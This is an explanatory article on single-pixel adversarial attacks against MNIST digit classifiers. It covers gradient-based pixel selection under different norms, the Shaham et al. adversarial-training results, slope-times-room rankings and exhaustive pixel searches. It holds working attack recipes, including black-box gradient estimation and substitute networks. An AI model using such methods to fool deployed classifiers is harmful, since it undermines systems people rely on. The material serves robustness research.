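# Single-pixel adversarial attacks on MNIST digit classifiers

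## Handwritten digits, gradients and ways to measure a change

A single-pixel adversarial attack changes one pixel of an image so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, mislabels it. Digit classifiers trained on MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale images of handwritten numerals, are convenient for studying such attacks because each image has only 784 pixels and a computer can test them all. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) came across the effect while testing a way to make networks more stable, and printed several digits that their network misread after a one-pixel change.

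### The digits

MNIST comes from two collections of scanned digits at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Census Bureau employees wrote one and high-school students wrote the other, and the employees' digits were much cleaner. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun et al. (1998) mixed the two so that the training and test sets would each contain both kinds of handwriting. They shrank each black-and-white scan to fit a 20×20-pixel box, which produced grey levels along the edges of the strokes, and then placed the digit's centre of mass in the middle of a 28×28 image. The resulting dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

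The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 scales each value to between 0 (empty background) and 1 (full ink). Each image is then a list of 784 values. Since the digit fits into a box of 400 pixels, at least 384 pixels of every image are blank, and a blank pixel's value can only increase.

The order of the test images matters when counting attacked images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the digits back to their writers and found that the first 5,001 test images come from students and the remaining 4,999 from just 48 Census employees. Classifiers make few of their errors on the employees' digits. An experiment on the first thousand test images therefore samples only the students' messier digits.

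### A small convolutional network

The simplest classifier that LeCun et al. tried was linear. For each of the ten digits, it multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. It picks the digit with the largest sum. It has 7,850 adjustable numbers (784 weights and one constant for each digit), and it got 12% of the test images wrong. Their convolutional network LeNet-5 got 0.95% wrong.

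A convolutional layer slides a small window over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It uses the same weights everywhere, so weights that detect the end of a stroke in one corner also detect it in another. One set of weights is called a filter, and each filter produces its own grid of outputs. The network that Shaham and colleagues trained has two such layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 5×5 pixels. Its units replace negative sums with zero. Each convolutional layer is followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of outputs. The last two layers are ordinary ones with 200 and 10 units, and each of the final ten outputs corresponds to one digit. The network classified 99.09% of the 10,000 test images correctly and got 91 wrong.

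A change to one pixel affects many sums in such a network. If the window moves one pixel at a time, as in LeNet-5, a pixel away from the edge lies inside 25 window positions. With 32 filters, it enters 800 sums in the first layer alone.

### Scores, margin and loss

The ten final outputs are the class scores, also called logits. The usual next step, described by Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. This gives ten positive numbers that sum to 1, which people treat as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in order, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability, and that class is the label.

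The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If c is the class that the network predicts for the unaltered image, and z_k(x) is the score of class k on image x, then

margin(x) = z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x).

The class c stays fixed while the image changes, and the label flips when the margin falls below zero. Suppose a network is shown a handwritten 7 and outputs a score of 9 for "7", 6 for "1", and lower scores for the other digits, so the margin is 3. A change to the image that lowers the score for "7" by 2 and raises the score for "1" by 1.5 brings the margin to −0.5, and the label becomes "1".

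The decision boundary between two digits is the set of images on which they tie for the highest score, so the margin there is zero. The margin is a difference in score, not a distance from that boundary in pixels. Doubling every weight and constant in the last layer would double every margin without changing any label.

Training uses the loss, which grows as the network does worse on a labelled image. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The loss usually rises as the margin falls, but no single loss value marks the point where the predicted label changes. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the predicted label must be right. A loss above 2.30 means that the true class has less than a tenth, so some other class must have more and the predicted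 label must be wrong. Between these values, the predicted label can be right or wrong. An attack can therefore raise the loss sixtyfold, from 0.01 to 0.6, without changing the predicted label.

### The input gradient

The input gradient lists how fast the loss, or the margin, changes as each pixel changes. For an MNIST image, it has 784 entries. If a pixel's entry in the loss gradient is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. If the entry is −2, lowering the pixel by 0.01 has the same effect.

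Backpropagation gets every entry in this list from one forward and one backward pass, which is faster than nudging each pixel in turn and rerunning the network 784 times. The forward pass runs the network as usual and keeps the intermediate results. The backward pass starts at the loss, whose rate of change with respect to itself is 1, and works back step by step to find how much each intermediate value contributed. Where a value feeds several later ones, the pass adds its contributions through each of them.

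*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) has a small example with two inputs:

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

The forward pass gives 0.693 for the logarithm, 10 for the product and −0.959 for the sine, so y = 11.652. In the backward pass, the rate of change of y is 1 with respect to the logarithm and the product, and −1 with respect to the sine, which is subtracted. The input x₁ affects the logarithm, with slope 1/2, and the product, with slope 5, so its rate is 1/2 + 5 = 5.5. The input x₂ affects the product, with slope 2, and the sine, with slope 0.284, so its rate is 2 − 0.284 = 1.716. One backward pass gives both rates. The calculation for a network is the same, but with more steps and 784 inputs.

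The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of inputs. According to the same survey, computing a full gradient typically takes two to three times as much work as computing the output alone, and always less than six times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure. The backward pass also needs memory for the stored intermediate results, but this is not a problem for a network of this size.

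Training and attacking both use the backward recurrence described by LeCun et al., which gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to each layer's weights and input. Training uses the weight derivatives to adjust the network. An attacker leaves the weights alone and follows the recurrence back to the first layer's input, which is the image.

The quantity the attacker differentiates also matters. When one rival class has nearly all the probability not assigned to the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is approximately a negative constant times the gradient of the margin, so ranking the pixels by either gradient gives almost the same order. The rankings can differ when several rivals share that probability.

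A gradient describes slopes at one point, so it can mispredict the effect of a large change. In the example above, the rate for x₂ predicts that moving x₂ from 5 to 6 will raise y by 1.716. The actual rise is 1.32, so the prediction is 30% too high. A pixel that goes from 0 to 1 crosses its entire range, and the slope may change along the way.

### Four ways to measure a change

In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction in the way the attacker wants. An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because it can produce any wrong label rather than one particular wrong label. In the context of single-pixel attacks, "flip" usually means a change to any wrong label.

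There are several ways to measure how similar an altered image is to the original, all based on the 784 pixel differences between them. The ℓ0 size is the number of pixels changed, by any amount. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute differences. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute difference at any one pixel. Carlini and Wagner work with ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, while Shaham and colleagues work with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so results on "sparse" changes do not always use the same measure.

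Two changes to the same digit show how much the four measures can differ. The first raises a single blank pixel from 0 to 1. The second changes all 784 pixels by 1/784 each, raising those at 0, lowering those at 1 and moving the rest in either direction.

| Size | One pixel moved from 0 to 1 | All 784 pixels moved by 1/784 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 784 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1/28 ≈ 0.036 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1/784 ≈ 0.0013 |

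The single-pixel change and the spread-out change are the same size in ℓ1. The spread-out change is 784 times as large in ℓ0, 1/28 as large in ℓ2, and 1/784 as large in ℓ∞. It moves each pixel by about a third of a grey level on the original scale of 0 to 255, so saving the image in the usual format would round it away.

A change of length 0.036 is about as small as the differences that arose when Yadav and Bottou rebuilt MNIST from the original scans. Their training digits differ from the official ones by a median ℓ2 distance of 8.7 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.034 on the scale from 0 to 1. A variant of LeNet-5 trained on the official digits had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test images and 0.81% on the rebuilt versions of the same images. Differences of that length have no noticeable effect on accuracy when nobody has chosen them to cause errors, but the error rate on rebuilt digits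 can't be used to predict the effect of a deliberately chosen change of the same length.

None of the four sizes measures what a person sees, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge for the three they use. A one-pixel change can count as small even though its ℓ∞ size is the largest possible, because a white dot on a black background is easy to spot but does not stop anyone from reading the 7 next to it. This reasoning applies only if the digit was legible to begin with. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people recognise essentially all MNIST digits. However, LeCun et al. judged some of the 82 test images that a LeNet-5 trained with extra, distorted digits got wrong to be genuinely ambiguous, and a flipped label on one of those would not be a serious error.

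The numbers also depend on the pixel scale. A full change of one pixel may count as 1 or as 255, so comparing attack sizes across papers requires checking the scale first.

### What the attacker can see

A backward pass requires the network's architecture and weights. NIST calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and "black-box" if the attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. White-box access is a strong assumption about a real attacker, but NIST studies it because it tests a system against the worst case.

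A black-box attacker's options depend on what the system returns. If it returns its ten probabilities, the attacker can change one pixel slightly, query again and calculate an approximate slope. Estimating the entire input gradient this way takes one query for the original image and 784 more, one for each pixel. If the system returns only a label, the attacker normally learns nothing from small changes, because the label stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary. The attacker can also train a substitute network by querying the hidden one, attack the substitute using its gradients, and try the results on the original, a method Carlini and Wagner cite from earlier work.

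Whether changing a single pixel can make the network misclassify an image depends only on the network, the image and the values that the pixel may take. The attacker's knowledge affects only how hard it is to find such a pixel.

### Three claims about sparse vulnerability

"Sparse vulnerability" can mean three things. The first is that changing one pixel, or a handful, is enough to flip the label. The second is that few pixels are critical, where a pixel is critical if some allowed value for it makes the classifier mislabel the image. The third is that few images are vulnerable, so the classifier still labels most digits in the test set correctly after any such change. Each of these can be true without the others. If changing any one of 300 pixels would flip the label of a certain 7, then one pixel is enough for that image, but it has many critical pixels. The test set could contain one such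 image or thousands.

The altered image and the classifier's wrong label are enough to show that changing one pixel can fool the classifier on a given image, regardless of how the attacker found the change.

Finding one pixel that works does not show how many others would have worked. Showing that critical pixels are few requires examining all 784, and testing each pixel only at 0 and 1 may not be enough, since the margin can fall below zero at some middle grey and recover by the time the pixel reaches 1. With a linear classifier, those two values would be enough, because each difference between two scores changes at a constant rate as the pixel changes. A large entry in the input gradient suggests that a pixel may be critical but does not prove it.

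Exposure is a rate, so measuring it requires a sample of images that weren't chosen for their weakness. By the formula that Yadav and Bottou use, a rate of 1% measured on all 10,000 test images has an uncertainty of about ±0.2 percentage points, while a rate of 10% measured on 100 images has an uncertainty of about ±6. Even with a large sample, an attack gives only a lower bound, because when it fails on an image it may have missed a pixel that would have worked. Showing that the remaining images are safe requires an exhaustive search or a proof.

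## Why an ℓ1 limit selects the pixel with the largest gradient

After one backward pass, an attacker has 784 slopes, one per pixel, and must use them to choose a change to the image. The best change depends on how the attacker measures its size. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best change, judging by the slopes, alters only one pixel, even though the limit allows any number to change. Shaham and colleagues arrived at their single-pixel flips this way.

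### Spending the whole budget on one pixel

Write J(x) for the loss on image x, g for its input gradient, and Δ for the list of changes to the 784 pixels. The attacker wants the Δ that makes J(x + Δ) as large as possible while its ℓ1 size, written ‖Δ‖₁, stays at or below a limit r. No formula solves this problem for a neural network in general, so the attacker replaces the loss with its first-order approximation, which treats every slope as constant:

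J(x + Δ) ≈ J(x) + ⟨g, Δ⟩, where ⟨g, Δ⟩ = g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄Δ₇₈₄.

The first term, J(x), is the same whatever the attacker does. What remains is to maximise ⟨g, Δ⟩ subject to ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ r. Let ‖g‖∞ stand for the largest magnitude among the entries of g. Then

⟨g, Δ⟩ ≤ |g₁||Δ₁| + … + |g₇₈₄||Δ₇₈₄| ≤ ‖g‖∞ (|Δ₁| + … + |Δ₇₈₄|) ≤ r‖g‖∞.

The first inequality holds because a product is never greater than its absolute value. The second replaces every |gᵢ| with the largest of them, and the third applies the ℓ1 limit. So no allowed change can raise the approximate loss by more than r‖g‖∞.

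One change reaches that maximum. Take the pixel j whose entry in g has the largest magnitude, move it by r in the direction that raises the loss, and leave the other 783 pixels alone:

Δ = r · sign(gⱼ) · eⱼ,

where eⱼ is the list with a 1 in position j and zeros everywhere else. If gⱼ is negative, the pixel goes down.

The limit r is the total amount by which the attacker can change the pixels. In the linear approximation, each unit of change to pixel i can add |gᵢ| to the loss, however much that pixel has already changed. Shifting any of the change from the pixel with the largest |gᵢ| to another pixel therefore makes the total increase in loss smaller. In a real network, the slope at the best pixel may flatten as that pixel changes, and a second pixel may then add more loss per unit before the attacker reaches the limit.

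*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the same formula and assumes, for simplicity, that only one entry has the largest magnitude. When several entries tie, the attacker can spend the whole budget on one of the tied pixels or divide it among them in any proportion, moving each in its harmful direction. The predicted rise is r‖g‖∞ either way. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) includes this case.

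Exact ties for the largest gradient entry should be rare in a trained network, because each entry is a sum of many different products. Near ties are a bigger problem in practice. If the second-largest entry is 99% of the largest, the chosen pixel has a predicted advantage of only 1%, and the approximation error can easily be larger than that. If every entry is zero, the gradient gives no reason to prefer any pixel.

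### The same problem with an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit

With an ℓ2 limit, the attacker maximises the same expression over all changes of Euclidean length at most r. The value of ⟨g, Δ⟩ is the length of g times the length of Δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best Δ has length r and points the same way as g:

Δ = r · g / ‖g‖₂.

The predicted rise is r‖g‖₂. This step moves every pixel with a non-zero slope, in proportion to the slope. Spreading the change across pixels helps because an ℓ2 limit restricts the sum of squared changes. Moving a pixel by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to that sum, so even a pixel with a modest slope is worth moving slightly.

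With an ℓ∞ limit, the pixels do not compete at all. Each may move by up to r regardless of what the others do, so the attacker moves every one of them the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

Δᵢ = r · sign(gᵢ) for every pixel i.

The predicted rise is r‖g‖₁, which is r times the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's entries. Pixels with zero gradient keep their original values.

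The three steps belong to one family. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) solves the problem for a general ℓp limit, where the size of a change is the p-th root of the sum of |Δᵢ|ᵖ. In the solution, each pixel moves a distance proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)).

At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and a pixel whose slope is half the largest moves half as far as the pixel with the largest slope. At p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, and it moves a quarter as far. At p = 1.1 the exponent is 10, and it moves about a thousandth as far. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the movement of every pixel except the one with the largest slope shrinks towards zero. As p grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, and the distances moved by all pixels with non-zero slopes approach the same value.

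(The formula that Lyu and colleagues print for p = 1 leaves out the sign and the absolute value. Taken literally, it would only ever raise pixels, which is wrong when the steepest slope is negative.)

For equal r, the predicted rise in loss is never larger for the ℓ1 step than for the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ step, since ‖g‖∞ ≤ ‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁. If all 784 slopes had the same magnitude, the ℓ∞ step would raise the approximate loss 784 times as much as the ℓ1 step. An ℓ1 attack therefore needs a much larger r to have much effect, so comparing attacks at the same r makes little sense.

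### A four-pixel example

Consider a linear classifier with two classes and images of four pixels. Its margin is w·x + b, the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Let

w = (0.5, −2, 1, 0.25), x = (0, 0.7, 1, 0.5) and b = 1.175.

The four products are 0, −1.4, 1 and 0.125. They add up to −0.275, and with the constant the margin is 0.9.

The gradient of this margin is w for every image. Moving a pixel against the sign of its weight lowers the margin. The second pixel's weight, −2, has the largest magnitude, so the attacker raises that pixel, and each increase of 0.01 lowers the margin by 0.02. Ignoring pixel limits, an increase of 0.45 brings the margin to zero, and any larger increase flips the label.

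Other ways of distributing a total change of 0.45 reduce the margin less. Lowering the third pixel by 0.45 leaves a margin of 0.45. Splitting the change equally between the second and third pixels leaves 0.225. Splitting it equally among all four leaves about 0.48, which is worse than changing the third pixel alone.

*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) turns this reasoning into a recipe for the smallest change that flips a label when the scores are approximately linear. For an ℓ1 limit, the attacker divides the margin by ‖g‖∞, where g is now the gradient of the margin, and moves one pixel that far. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, the divisor is ‖g‖₂ or ‖g‖₁. With ten digits there are nine rival classes, so the attacker can do the sum for each of them and keep the smallest answer. In the four-pixel example there is only one rival, and the three steps that just reach the boundary are these:

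| Step | Changes to the four pixels | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0, +0.45, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| ℓ2 | −0.085, +0.339, −0.169, −0.042 | 0.635 | 0.390 | 0.339 |
| ℓ∞ | −0.24, +0.24, −0.24, −0.24 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Each of the three steps is the smallest only when measured in its own norm. The ℓ∞ step changes no pixel by more than 0.24, but its total change across all pixels is more than twice that of the ℓ1 step.

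Pixel values are limited, and the second pixel can only rise from 0.7 to 1, which leaves the margin at 0.3 and the label unchanged. *Mind the box* (2021) shows that including the limits in the problem can spread the steepest ℓ1 step over several pixels. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that an attack that repeats the step computed without the limits can get stuck pushing one pixel against its limit.

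The loss is nonlinear even in this example, where the margin is linear. With two classes and cross-entropy, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), or 0.341 at a margin of 0.9. Its slope with respect to the second pixel is 0.578, so the first-order approximation predicts that raising that pixel by 0.45 will add 0.260 to the loss. The true increase is 0.352. For half the step, the predicted increase is 0.130 and the true increase is 0.152. Halving the step therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, from 0.092 to 0.022.

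For a smooth loss, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps of size r come within an error of order r² of the best possible attack of that size. The same Taylor expansion covers the ℓ1 step. But this guarantee is only useful when r is small, and a single-pixel attack may need an r close to 1 because it must put into one pixel the change that the other two steps divide among hundreds.

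### What concentrating the change costs

The recipe from *Learning with a Strong Adversary* also gives a rough idea of which images a single pixel could flip. For a linear margin, the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the label has length margin/‖g‖₂, while a single pixel has to change by margin/‖g‖∞, which is ‖g‖₂/‖g‖∞ times as much. This ratio is 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero gradient, and 28 (√784) if all 784 pixels have gradients of equal magnitude. In the four-pixel example it is 1.15, because the second weight dominates the others.

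Lyu and colleagues measured ℓ2 distances of this sort for linear classifiers trained on MNIST. They moved each training image along the gradient of the loss until its label changed from correct to wrong. The classifiers differed in the strength of their regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated fits during training. The mean distance was 0.27 with the weakest regularisation and 1.27 with the strongest.

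A pixel between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, so for an image at the mean distance of 0.27, a single-pixel flip is plausible only if the factor is below about 3.6. A gradient with equal slopes on 13 pixels and zero on the rest has a factor of about 3.6. At a distance of 1.27, changing one pixel would not normally be enough even if the gradient were zero on every other pixel. These are estimates for a linear classifier and an average image. Distances for the weakly regularised classifier had a standard deviation of 0.15, so many of its images were much closer to the boundary than 0.27.

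A convolutional network has a different gradient at every image, and its margins and slopes can't be derived from these figures, so the step had to be tested on a real network.

### The study by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban

Shaham and colleagues wanted to make networks more stable through robust optimisation, which fits a model to the worst case within a set of allowed inputs instead of to the training inputs alone. Their procedure repeatedly looks for the change to each training image that raises the loss most within a size limit, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has altered.

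Searching thoroughly for the worst change at every update would be slow, so each update used a single steepest-ascent step instead. Separate experiments used ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. The ℓ∞ step was already known as the fast gradient sign method. By the derivation above, the ℓ1 step changed only the pixel with the largest entry in the gradient.

They first trained the convolutional network in the ordinary way, reaching 99.09% test accuracy, and attacked it with all three steps. The ℓ1 step made it misclassify some images. Their figure shows several test digits that the network classified correctly. Below each is a copy with one pixel changed and circled, which the network misclassified. Finding the pixel took only one gradient calculation per image.

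Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 adversarial examples across the three steps, all made from test images that the network had classified correctly. They do not report how many of these came from the ℓ1 step, how many images they attacked, or whether one digit could be counted three times, once for each step. Dividing 1,203 by the 9,909 test images that the network classified correctly would therefore not give a success rate for any of the attacks, including the single-pixel one.

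The 2015 preprint also omits the step size, r, which matters more for the ℓ1 attack than for the others because the plain ℓ1 step moves the chosen pixel by exactly r. If r is greater than 1, the result is always outside the allowed range of 0 to 1. Even if r is 0.5, a pixel that starts at 0.7 and needs to rise ends at 1.2. The preprint does not state whether the altered pixels stayed within the range or were clipped to it, and a figure may show 1.2 and 1 as the same white. The size of the single-pixel changes therefore can't be determined from the preprint's text and figures. The preprint links to the experiment scripts, and a journal version appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2018.

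This makes the examples weaker evidence than they first appear. An altered file with a pixel value of 1.2 is not an MNIST image in the usual sense, and a system that accepts only ordinary image files would never receive it. Later attacks that keep pixel values within the limits are needed to show that predictions also flip on valid images.

### Retraining against the three steps

Shaham and colleagues then used their procedure to train three more networks, one for each limit, and tested them on the ordinary test set and on the 1,203 adversarial examples.

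| Network | Accuracy on the test set | Test images wrong | Accuracy on the 1,203 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.09% | 91 | 0% |
| Retrained with ℓ1 steps | 99.16% | 84 | 33.83% |
| Retrained with ℓ2 steps | 99.28% | 72 | 76.55% |
| Retrained with ℓ∞ steps | 99.33% | 67 | 79.96% |

The first row shows zero because the collection contains only images that fooled this network. All three retrained networks also did slightly better on ordinary digits, though the ℓ1 gain of seven images out of 10,000 could easily be luck. The order of the other two is also uncertain. Lyu and colleagues trained different networks on MNIST with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps and got slightly fewer errors with ℓ2, 39 against 41 in their convolutional network.

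The large gap is in the last column, where the network retrained with ℓ1 steps got about 407 of the 1,203 examples right and the other two got more than 900. Lyu and colleagues offer a possible reason, although they ran no ℓ1 experiments. Training on images altered by a steepest-ascent step approximately adds the predicted rise to the loss. For an ℓ∞ limit, this rise is r‖g‖₁, so training pushes down every slope, while for an ℓ1 limit it is r‖g‖∞, which depends only on the largest slope.

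In the four-pixel example, shrinking the third weight from 1 to 0.5 lowers ‖w‖₁ from 3.75 to 3.25, which reduces the ℓ∞ penalty. But ‖w‖∞ stays at 2, so the ℓ1 penalty doesn't change. Shrinking the third weight can reduce the ℓ1 penalty only after the second weight has come down to the same level. A network trained with the ℓ1 penalty could therefore keep hundreds of moderate slopes, which the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps exploit.

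That would explain the result if most of the 1,203 examples came from the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps, but the collection's make-up is unknown. An ℓ1 step size too small to have much effect on training would produce the same gap. Results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories, also suggest that the penalty is not the only cause. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,712 adversarial examples from that dataset, and the networks retrained with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps classified 56.31%, 59.92% and 65.01% of them correctly. The order is the same as on MNIST, but the ℓ1 network is only about nine points behind the best one, compared with 46 on MNIST.

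Reading the last column as robustness has a more basic problem. Shaham and colleagues made all 1,203 examples for the old network, using its gradients. Another network has slightly different decision boundaries, so it may classify some of these images correctly whether or not its training made it more stable. The natural comparison would be a second network with ordinary training and a different random starting point, but they don't report one, so we can't tell how much of the 33.83% is due to the ℓ1 training.

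The experiments included new attacks on each of the three retrained networks, using that network's own gradients. All three were clearly harder to fool than the original at various step sizes. But these attacks all used the ℓ∞ step, which changes nearly every pixel by a small amount. The network trained to withstand the ℓ1 step was never attacked with a new one, so the experiments don't show whether changing a single pixel could still fool it.

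## Finding the pixel that flips the label

The ℓ1 step picks the pixel with the steepest slope. That is the best choice for a tiny change, but flipping a label with one pixel usually takes a large change, and the pixel with the steepest slope can then be the wrong one. Its value may reach 0 or 1 before the label flips, or its slope may change as its value changes.

### Slope times room

In the four-pixel example, the second pixel has the steepest slope, but raising it to its maximum of 1 leaves the margin at 0.3. The third pixel's slope is half as steep, but the pixel starts at 1, and lowering it to 0 reduces the margin by 1.0, to −0.1, which flips the label.

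The distance a pixel can move in the harmful direction before it reaches 0 or 1 is its room. Let g be the gradient of the margin, which the attacker wants to lower. If gᵢ is positive, the harmful direction is down and the room is xᵢ. If gᵢ is negative, the harmful direction is up and the room is 1 − xᵢ. (With the gradient of the loss, which the attacker wants to raise, the two directions swap.) While the slope stays constant, moving pixel i a distance d in the harmful direction lowers the margin by |gᵢ|d. An attacker who may change only one pixel has no reason to stop early, so d is the whole room and the predicted drop is

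sᵢ = |gᵢ| × roomᵢ.

The attacker should pick the pixel with the largest sᵢ, and expects a flip if that drop exceeds the margin.

| Pixel | Starting value | Slope of the margin | Room | Slope magnitude × room | Margin after the full move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.775 |

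If the attack also has an ℓ1 limit r, the pixel can change by at most the smaller of r and its room. In the example, the second pixel remains the best choice until r reaches 0.6, when the third becomes equally good. The uncorrected rule therefore picks the wrong pixel only when the change is large, but a single-pixel attack tends to need large changes.

With ten digits, the attacker repeats the comparison for each of the nine rivals, which takes ten backward passes, one for each class score. A pixel is promising if its predicted drop exceeds the gap for at least one rival. For a linear classifier the prediction is exact, so if no drop is large enough, no single pixel can flip the label.

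The room a pixel has to move in the harmful direction matters a great deal on MNIST because so much of each image is blank. A blank pixel has a room of 1 if that direction is up and 0 if it is down. The pixel with the steepest slope may be a blank one that would have to go below black, and an attack that respects the limits on pixel values cannot use it.

### A test on ten digits

In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) measured how well slopes find the right pixel. They used ten MNIST training images, one of each digit, and a small network with four layers of ten units and 92% accuracy. For each of the 784 pixels, they ran a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. The pixel had to stay within its limits, the label had to change, and every unit inside the network had to stay on or off as it was before.

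They then ranked the pixels in several ways and counted how far down each list the first successful pixel came. One ranking used the magnitude of the slope of the predicted class's score. Another used that slope multiplied by the pixel's value. If black is 0, this product is how much the score falls when the attacker turns the pixel black. For any pixel where darkening lowers the score, it is therefore the slope times how far the pixel can move.

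| Digit | Pixels that work | Tries needed, ranked by slope magnitude | Tries needed, ranked by slope × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 60 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 119 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 254 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 36 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 47 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 142 | 19 |
| 9 | 3 | 169 | 13 |

The pixel with the largest product flipped the label on four of the ten images, and the pixel with the steepest slope flipped it on none. On average, finding a pixel that flipped the label took 8 tries with the product ranking, 77 with the slope ranking, and 286 with a plain scan from the top-left corner.

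The product only approximates slope times room. Gopinath and colleagues normalised the pixel values, so one pixel in the 3 has a value of about 1.5, and black may not be 0. They also computed slopes only for the predicted class's score, although a pixel can flip the label by raising another class's score. Results from ten images and a network that misclassifies 8% of digits can't establish a rate for better classifiers. Still, a drop from 254 tries to 21 on the same image is large, and the corrected score requires only an extra multiplication.

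The condition on the units also makes the counts minimums. A pixel that fails this test may still flip the label after some units have switched, and the pixel with the steepest slope could be one such pixel.

### Bends in the network

In a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, the graph of the margin against a pixel's value is straight until some unit switches on or off, where it bends. Each first-layer sum changes at a constant rate as the pixel's value changes, so each first-layer unit can switch at most once. In the network that Shaham and colleagues attacked, one pixel can enter 800 of these sums, so the first layer alone can produce up to 800 bends. Pooling and the later layers can add more.

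A large step along the gradient may therefore fail, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, point out for one-step attacks. A made-up margin with one bend shows how. Suppose that, as a blank pixel's value v rises from 0 to 1, the margin is

margin(v) = 0.4 − v + 2 × max(0, v − 0.5).

At v = 0 the slope is −1 and the room is 1, so the corrected score predicts that the margin will drop by 1 and the label will flip. The margin falls from 0.4 to −0.1 at v = 0.5. Then a unit switches on, the slope becomes +1, and the margin returns to 0.4 at v = 1. An attacker who moves the pixel all the way sees no effect, although any value between 0.4 and 0.6 would have flipped the label.

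Bends in the margin function can also make a gradient ranking miss a pixel that flips the label. If a pixel with value v gives margin(v) = 0.4 − max(0, v − 0.5), the slope at v = 0 is zero because the ReLU unit is off, so the ranking puts the pixel last. Setting v to 1 lowers the margin to −0.1, which flips the label.

An attacker with access to the weights can deal with some of this by using the gradient only to order the candidates. The attacker ranks the pixels by slope times how far each can move, tries the first at full range and perhaps at a few greys, and moves on to the next if the label hasn't changed. This takes one backward pass plus one forward pass per trial. The trials rule out pixels that the gradient wrongly ranks high, but the attacker may stop before reaching a pixel that would flip the label but is ranked low. Failing with the first 20 candidates therefore doesn't show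 that the other 764 would fail too.

### Trying every pixel

MNIST images are small enough that an attacker can test every pixel instead of using the gradient. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software package of ready-made attacks, includes one that sets each pixel in turn to black or white and checks the label. Testing both values for all 784 pixels takes 1,568 trials, but at least 384 of these set a pixel to black that is already black, so at most 1,184 are needed. The attacker needs only the classifier's label, and the trials are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in large batches.

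If setting some pixel to black or white flips the label, this search finds that pixel. It would miss the pixel in the first example with a bend, where only middle greys flip the label.

An ordinary image file can hold only 256 grey levels, so a search can try every single-pixel change that the file can store. Each pixel has 255 other values, which gives 199,920 altered images for each digit. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, no such change can make it misclassify that digit. Searching the whole test set takes about two billion classifications, which is a lot of computing but feasible for a network this small. An attacker who knows the weights can cover all values from 0 to 1, including those that a file can't store, by checking 0, 1 and every bend in between. This works because the margin between two neighbouring bends is always smallest at one end.

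In *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch*, a blog post with code, Trencseni (2019) ran half of the two-value search on all 10,000 test images. He set each of the 784 positions to white in turn, which took 7.84 million classifications. The convolutional network was 98.9% accurate, and he excluded the 110 images it already misclassified. Of the remaining 9,890 images, 69 (0.7%) flipped.

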